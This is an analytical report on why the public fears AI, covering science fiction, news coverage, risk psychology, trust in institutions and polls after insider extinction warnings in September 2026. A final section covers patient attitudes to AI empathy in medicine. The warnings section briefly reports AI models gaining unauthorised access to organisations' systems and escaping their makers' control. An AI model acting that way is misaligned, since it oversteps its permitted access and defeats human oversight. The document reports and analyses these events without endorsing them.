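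The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a more direct test in Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" in only some versions of the questions. They first asked half the sample which science-fiction films and series they had seen, to bring those stories to mind. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of it. Carpenter concludes that campaigners against such weapons channel a fear people already have.

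A reminder is much weaker than a film, though, let alone decades of films. It is also hard to find people who have never seen a film about AI. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films. If nearly everyone has absorbed the same images, comparing heavy and light viewers will miss any effect the images have had on everyone. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because people who already worry about machines may be more drawn to films about them. The stronger reaction among reminded fans is better evidence, since the reminder was assigned at random, but it applies only to a small group and to weapons.

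Fiction can change attitudes, but not always as people expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. After reviewing research on fiction about AI and robots, Pintér concludes that its influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. He also discusses Jenny Kitzinger's argument that science fiction serves scientists as an alibi, because they can attribute the public's worries to films instead of answering them.

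The evidence fits best with films supplying images for a fear that has other causes as well.

### News coverage after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Software labelled the "frames" in every sentence that mentioned AI, meaning the kinds of situation its words describe and who or what plays each part. The researchers then drew 400 sentences with frames related to danger, half from before the launch and half from after, and two people independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

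All 400 sentences already had something to do with danger, so the result does not mean that two thirds of AI news was alarming. Among all articles, the share with at least one danger-related frame rose more modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. The average number of articles per month also rose, from 132 to 842. Together, these figures imply that the number of articles touching on danger grew from about 50 a month to nearly 380, so readers probably noticed the increase in volume more than the change in tone.

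Much of the change came from stories about particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Mentions of vague threats from AI in general also became about twice as common, reaching 28% or 30.5% of the danger-related sentences, depending on the coder. Some of the shift may reflect a different mix of outlets, because hardly any of the Fox News articles in the sample were from before the launch.

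News about AI's harms has focused more on social and legal problems than on human survival. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to sort the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Half of the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and 14.2% covered effects on people's minds and relationships, including over-reliance and the loss of human touch. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control. Right-leaning outlets mentioned these risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

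Far more Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about extinction than would be expected if people's fears simply mirrored the amount of coverage. However, a single article about the end of humanity may stay with a reader longer than ten about copyright.

Neither study measured what readers thought, so neither can show that the news frightened anyone. Concern about AI in Pew's polls rose in the same months as the coverage, but ChatGPT was also released then and could have caused both. Editors may also print more warnings because their readers are already worried. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, most studies of news coverage from before ChatGPT found that it was positive about AI overall, yet in 2021 twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited.

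Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. These people may simply have more to say about AI, good and bad. To isolate the effect of alarming news, researchers have to randomly assign people to read it, as in the experiments on warnings in the next section.

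### Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of hazards such as nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths a hazard was likely to cause in a year, but the lay people's ratings depended much more on the kind of hazard.

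In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic grouped the characteristics that shape how people judge hazards into two factors. "Dread" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and put the risks on some people while others get the benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread mattered most. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

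Advanced AI scores high on nearly every part of dread. Human extinction would be the largest possible catastrophe, and nobody could opt out. Many people also feel they have no say. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?", and another thought it was too late because "that shit's out of the bottle now". Many also suspect that companies will profit while everyone else bears the risk.

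Unfamiliarity only partly explains these fears. The technology is new, and even its developers find its inner workings hard to observe, but hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. They may still see only part of what can go wrong. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Most participants knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. Hidden dangers can frighten people, but they can also go unnoticed. Learning more about AI doesn't necessarily reassure people. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, whereas people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

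Slovic did this work long before ChatGPT, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used his general method with 1,100 people in Germany, but did not measure dread or controllability. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. They saw the greatest risks in criminals misusing AI, AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare.

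Across the 71 statements, participants' average ratings of risk and usefulness together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in how positively they viewed the statements on average. Usefulness mattered somewhat more than risk, and how likely people thought the development was made no significant difference. The 96.5% is so high partly because "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, and because averaging over many people removes most individual disagreement.

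The German results also suggest that people don't object to every machine that provides company. Participants gave AI as a conversation partner in elderly care the second most positive rating of all 71 statements, but they saw little use in AI that reduces our need for relationships. Perhaps they imagined a lonely elderly person, for whom the machine would add company without replacing anyone.

### Trust in companies and governments

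People who can't judge a technology themselves have to rely on those who build and regulate it, and Americans have little confidence in either. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic (2026), 15% of 51,993 Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68% of Americans in the summer of 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

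Distrust probably makes people more fearful, because a risk seems worse when the people in charge of it seem careless or greedy. But people who already fear AI will also tend to distrust the companies making it, and these surveys can't separate these two effects. A person's general outlook may also matter. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home worried less about every harm listed. They also trusted every institution more, including those not involved in building AI.

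### Do people who use AI fear it less?

People who use AI often think better of it overall, but worry about some specific harms just as much as people who use it less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and compared them by how often they had used AI in the past month. "Heavy" users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expected a negative effect over ten years on… | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
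|---|---|---|---|
| the United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Even heavy users were evenly divided about AI's effect on the country as a whole, with 29% expecting it to be positive and 29% negative. People can learn from using a chatbot that it helps with homework, but they learn little about what employers will do or where the data goes. This may be why use made a difference to views on education but almost none to views on jobs or privacy.

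In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, people who used AI at work every day were less likely to fear job loss (54%) than those who didn't use it at all (70%). Job loss was the most common fear overall, at 64%. Anthropic asked which harms people felt personally concerned by, while Annenberg asked what would happen to jobs in general. Someone who uses AI well at work may feel safe while expecting others to lose out. When Annenberg asked in February and March about respondents' own jobs, 29% of all respondents, or about four in ten of those with a job, feared losing work or hours to AI.

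None of this shows that using AI makes people less afraid of it. Nearly two thirds of Anthropic's most frequent users described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Many of them therefore probably liked AI before they used it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users were more worried than others about human extinction.

In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to be heavy users of AI (37% against 21%), but also more likely to expect it to harm the country (47% against 30%) and to have a negative effect on employment (69% against 50%). This suggests that familiarity isn't the main influence on people's optimism about AI. Fear for their own jobs doesn't seem to explain young adults' pessimism either, since in the spring only 29% of under-30s had that worry, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49.

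## How do warnings from AI insiders change public opinion?

In September 2026, a departing Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone drew more than 150 million views on X. Polls over the following month found little change in what Americans thought of AI. Many had believed for years that it could threaten humanity, and opinion of AI in general had soured before the warning. In experiments, alarming articles and talks change some answers immediately, and one such talk mostly changed the answers of people who had heard little about the subject before.

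### The warnings of September 2026

OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in was one of several such incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, as Hajdari reports in *'A gamble with our lives'*. In July, after the OpenAI models' escape, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed it, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports roughly 1,400 signatories.

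On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but believed that less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. He thought the summer's incidents had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down, and that avoiding a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

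Several of his former colleagues backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. People outside the company also supported him. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction.

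The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the risks of cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, described the alarm as a "doom loop" and argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could limit the harm. At the time, his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models. Some critics suspected AI companies of using fear as marketing. Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes his sincerity more believable, but it doesn't show that he is right.

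Coxon claimed that people building AI fear it could kill everyone. His colleagues could confirm this by describing their own fears, but those fears are much weaker evidence that AI could actually do so. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though it also thought it reckless to ignore people who see new models before the public does.

### Why did this warning spread so far?

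People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post had drawn 142 million views after about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

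These figures count views rather than people. Lichtenberg treats 100 million views as the opinions of 100 million accounts, but one account can produce many views, and many people scroll past a post without reading it or agreeing with it.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, but opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

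This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. It offered opponents three reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People with those complaints may be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but the complaints have nothing to do with superintelligence. The timing doesn't fit well either. Leike's post, published before the backlash, drew about six times as many views as Sharma's did in its first two days, when opinion was already turning.

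Coxon's warning was also blunter than Leike's or Sharma's. Senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with it, and the Hugging Face break-in had given readers a recent example of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. With only one warning on this scale, we can't tell which difference mattered most.

### Availability cascades

Chance may also have mattered. In an availability cascade, repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea from people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people keep seeing a shared warning, they find the danger easier to imagine, so they take it more seriously and share the warning themselves. Politicians have another reason to join in, since silence might make them look indifferent.

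An information cascade, a related process in which each person treats other people's behaviour as evidence, can mislead even careful people. Suppose people judge a warning one after another. The warning is initially as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. Everyone can see earlier people's decisions but not their hunches.

If the first two people both endorse the warning, the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1. If the third person's hunch is that it is false, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours the warning, so she endorses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position and endorses it whatever their own hunch. A thousand endorsements are then no better evidence than the first two. The chance that the first two people both endorse a warning is 1 in 9 if it is false and 4 in 9 if it is true.

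Lichtenberg stresses that cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones. How widely a post spreads is therefore no reason to believe or dismiss it, and the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

Hubinger and Marks work on these risks and had very probably formed their views before Coxon posted anything, so their agreement adds some evidence. It is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because the three worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Most of the people who shared the post had no comparable knowledge, so the number of shares is almost no evidence about the risk.

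### What changed in the polls?

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. To find out whether the news changed people's views, we need to compare their answers to the same questions before and after it. Reuters/Ipsos repeated two older questions in a larger poll that ended on 5 October, which CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers.

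| Poll | View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sep 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, US adults | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (Aug 2026) | 39% (Sep 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos in CNA, US registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | About the same (Aug 2025) | 62% (Oct 2026) |
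| Reuters/Ipsos in CNA, US registered voters | The US government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike | 49% (Aug 2025) | 57% (Oct 2026) |

The first two changes are small enough to be sampling error. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the margin on the difference between the two polls is nearly 5 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% was the highest since the pollster first asked the question in March, but the 3-point rise is also within the roughly 4-point margin on the difference.

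These two questions are also poor tests of Coxon's warning, because one is about people's day-to-day lives and the other is about AI's effects now. Someone could become convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone in 2035 and still think today's chatbots do more good than harm.

The October question about the future of humankind is a much better test. About the same share of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity at risk in October 2026 as in August 2025, although in between they could have heard about the Hugging Face break-in, the open letter and Coxon's resignation. The poll included 3,526 registered voters and had a margin of error of 2 points, so a large rise would probably have been visible. Belief may have fallen during the year and then recovered in September, but nothing in the other polls suggests this. Opposition to letting AI choose military targets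 rose by 8 points over the same period, so voters' views of AI could change.

The 62% probably stayed stable partly because the question, like the similar one Reuters/Ipsos asked in 2023, is so easy to agree with that most people already did. Coxon's post may have convinced some of them that the danger is closer or more probable, but their answer would have stayed the same. To detect that kind of change, pollsters would have to repeat a question that asks for a probability or sets a deadline.

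The clearest shifts in opinion came before September. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete from 21% to 30%. Gallup (2026), which published its results before Coxon resigned, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The figure had been 40% in 2023, so part of the worsening of opinion reversed an earlier improvement.

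YouGov's results give more support to the idea that fear of extinction has grown, at least among some Americans. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise among liberals could have come at any time between the two polls, but it shows that a national figure can hide a large change in one group.

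Party differences were just as clear after the warnings. In a poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans had also heard alarm from their own side. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, had called the risk "scary as hell", but President Trump continued to back fast development.

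YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. The warnings may have contributed, but worry about AI's impact includes many concerns besides extinction, such as jobs.

### Experiments with alarming articles

Polls before and after a news event can't separate its effect from that of other events in the meantime. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after they read about AI. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans through an online research platform and randomly assigned each a set of articles. They kept the 815 people who passed a reading test. Of these, 97 had read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear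 weapons".

The researchers used Bayes factors to measure the evidence that views had changed. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the results are ten times more probable if views changed than if they didn't. A huge Bayes factor is very strong evidence of a change, but the change itself may be small.

| Readers' views after the alarming articles | Bayes factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
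| AI's overall impact on society | 147,324 for a change | More negative |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 37 for a change | Less confident |
| Whether AI will match or replace human workers | 7 against a change | Little or no change |
| How responsible developers are for harm | 3 against a change | Little or no change |
| Whether people will lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Unclear |

The result on social impact is the most convincing, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers avoided repetition by asking different questions before and after, and everyone got the same questions in the same order. Some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing could therefore come from differences between the questions. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, but an experiment with only 97 readers and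 different questions could easily have missed an effect.

Hou and colleagues assigned the articles at random, but they measured the effect of the alarming ones only by comparing readers' answers before and after, without using the other groups as a control. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected. The second survey came straight after the reading, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

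The main purpose of the experiment was to test a common complaint that humanlike language, such as saying that a chatbot "hallucinates", misleads the public about what AI is. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about either the models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these articles used humanlike wording, for example that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the evidence on the other was inconclusive. Readers seem to respond more to what an article claims about AI than to whether it describes AI like a person, though years of humanlike language could still have an effect that one session can't show.

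### An evening with a book about extinction

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who had heard an extended argument that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that chatbots learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

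About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose from seven probability ranges to say how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Most respondents (61%) didn't change their answer.

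| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense if people who know the arguments have already taken them into account. The groups that knew the arguments had not started with higher estimates, so they weren't too close to 100% to move. The experts' 20% represents only two people out of ten, so it tells us little. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, perhaps because they had understood something new, or because they hadn't yet heard the best objections.

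The study has serious weaknesses as evidence about the public. People who spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title are unusual, and their average estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. The people least impressed by the talk may have been among those who didn't complete the second survey. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard beforehand, and someone who has just learned a lot may underestimate what they knew before. The study had no comparison group, and respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

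The results still suggest why Coxon's post on X could reach so many people without changing the polls. The Harvard audience spent an hour on the reasons for expecting extinction and the objections to them. Readers of the post mostly learned that people at AI companies were afraid. Anyone who had followed Hinton's warnings since 2023 already knew that, and someone new to the subject might need to hear the reasons before changing their mind.

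### Do extinction warnings mobilise people?

Even a warning that changes minds may not lead anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

A survey on 20–21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential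 risk ranked last or second-last among most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, who also tend to be more worried about extinction in polls.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives. The first reason fits the results poorly, because weapons of mass destruction and harm to children both beat existential risk as themes, even though they also remind people of death. In focus groups, people who discussed children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The third reason fits better, because parents can easily imagine a child growing attached to a chatbot and people know what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

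The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. One message would come last whether all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition or none would. The ranking is also an average, so a message that appeals to few people but turns some of them into committed activists could rank low. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, to act, but they regard such people as unusual.

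The events of September 2026 contradict their claim that appeals about such threats "struggle to capture attention". Their test used short, anonymous messages, so it could not measure the effect of a messenger like Coxon, an insider who had just given up his job and his shares. The Hugging Face break-in had also made the danger less abstract.

Their claim about action has held up better so far. Local opposition to data centres, which is largely about bills and water, was blocking projects months before Coxon resigned. Jobs also still worry more people than extinction does. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62% thought it could put humankind at risk. In The Argument's poll from before the summer, Jain found that hardly any voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues. Repeating that question now would be the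 most direct way to find out whether these voters' priorities changed in September.

Politicians reacted much faster than voters. By the day after Coxon's post, members of both parties in Congress were calling for action, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios. Some of the political activity began earlier, since Senator Bernie Sanders had presented a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. Still, the reaction in Congress suggests that a warning can influence policy without first changing public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when an issue ranks low among the public's priorities, elites and institutions mostly determine what happens.

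## Will AI take the human empathy out of medicine?

In most experiments, people rate written replies from AI as more empathetic than replies from doctors. Many patients still fear that AI will leave them with less human contact, and most Americans want a person involved in reading their medical scans. These findings are compatible because a message can sound caring even if nobody cares. In the 1970s, Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, argued that such programs should be kept out of therapy for this reason.

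### Weizenbaum's objection

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who lets the client do most of the talking. ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence and used rules to turn it into a reply, usually a question. The word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can plausibly pretend to know almost nothing about the world, according to *The Limits of Computation*, a history of the program.

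Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He had not realised that a short session with a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read too much understanding into a computer's words.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, however well the computers perform them. He accepted that a computer could make psychiatric judgements and that some might be correct, but thought it would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He set no limit on how intelligent computers could become, but argued that their intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because they learn about the world differently from people.

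John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no good objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that a lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that people who received therapy from a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. He thought many surgeons already saw their patients, and eventually themselves, this way after years of cutting and sewing. Haslam later called this kind of perception mechanistic dehumanisation.

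Part of Weizenbaum's argument is a prediction about how patients will see themselves. Researchers could test it by questioning patients before and after a course of machine therapy, but the main experiments on AI empathy have instead measured how people rate messages. High ratings wouldn't have reassured Weizenbaum, because he was worried by how readily ELIZA's users confided in it.

According to a 1976 review by the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, reproduced in akito-fujita (2023), Weizenbaum saw no benefit that could justify tools that replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Weizenbaum's argument is weaker for people who would otherwise get no help. Buchanan answered that competent doctors will learn what a tool can and can't do before they use it. That is reasonable for software that a doctor uses, but it doesn't help a patient who consults a chatbot alone.

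### What patients fear now

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 61.8% of 12,669 patients feared that AI could reduce their interaction with physicians, and 61.7% were concerned that it could replace physicians. Two thirds of patients over 48 feared less interaction, compared with 57% of younger patients. Self-described AI experts were only somewhat less likely to be concerned about replacement (52%) than patients who said they knew nothing about AI (62%).

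People readily express concern about a danger that a survey names, so these figures may overstate how much patients worry in practice. The worry also seems to depend on what the AI does. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* asked about software that listens in on appointments but leaves the doctor in the room, and only a minority appeared to fear losing the personal side of the visit. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of earlier research, found more specific worries, including shorter appointments and fewer chances to ask questions.

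Patients also fear that a machine will treat them as an average case. In 2019, consumer researchers Chiara Longoni and her colleagues named this worry "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI is less able than a human to account for what is particular about a patient. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 patients doubted that AI could match human empathy and individualised care. A 57-year-old man imagined a future in which "the doctor no longer thinks" and people just do what the AI tells them. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a British study, a 75-year-old woman hoped that her doctor would not just glance at the computer's output and hand over a prescription.

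These fears are only partly about the technology. Like AI, doctors rely on patterns from other patients when they follow a guideline, and software that analyses a patient's whole record might detect details that a doctor with ten minutes would miss. But a patient who thinks she is an exception can tell the doctor and see whether the doctor takes her seriously.

People also worry that nobody will answer for errors. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, members of the public asked who would be responsible if AI-assisted care harmed them. Respondents also worried that clinicians would blame AI for their own mistakes, while health workers wanted to know how far they would be liable for mistakes made by AI. In related focus groups, reported in *Barriers and facilitators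 to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, participants valued clinicians for human contact and as a safeguard in case the AI failed.

### Why 81% want both a human and AI

A Quinnipiac University poll asked 1,397 American adults in March 2026 to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

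Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes this result to a lack of trust in AI. Distrust may be part of the reason, but the pollsters did not tell respondents that adding a human would make the reading less accurate. Respondents could reasonably assume that two readers catch more errors than one. They may also have wanted someone to explain the result or take responsibility for it. Only the 14% who wanted a human alone clearly rejected the more accurate reader, so the poll is weak evidence that most people would give up accuracy for human contact. To test that, a pollster would have to tell respondents how many more tumours the AI and human together would miss than the AI alone.

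In June 2026, 72% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that health workers tell them if they use AI in their care, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). At least eight in ten wanted to be told when AI helps to read scans, diagnose conditions or explain lab results. But telling patients may lower their trust. In AARP's *Artificial Intelligence Usage by Health Care Providers*, 27% of older adults said the use of AI decreased their trust, and only 4% said it increased it.

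Willingness to accept AI in medicine has also fallen. The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,007 adults for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) in January 2026 and found that 42% were open to AI as part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The share who believed AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%.

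### Which parts of empathy can text show?

Psychologists divide empathy into parts that don't always occur together. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) distinguishes understanding what someone thinks or feels, sharing the feeling, and being moved to relieve the person's suffering. A surgeon may understand that a patient is terrified, and want to help, without feeling terrified too. That may be healthier for the surgeon. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) cites research that links sharing emotions to more burnout, and understanding and compassion to less.

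A written reply can show understanding fairly well. If it identifies what a patient fears most, she can recognise that it is right, whoever wrote it. But it can only claim to share her feeling, because "I feel your pain" reads the same whether or not it is true. Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience, so they regard a chatbot's claim to share a feeling as fake. A reply can also express a wish to help, but we judge whether that wish is sincere mainly by what the writer does afterwards, such as chasing a late test result or phoning in the evening.

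Messages from humans have the same limits, since a tired doctor can type "I'm sorry to hear that" and feel nothing. The difference is that a doctor could have meant it, and the patient may be able to find out at the next appointment.

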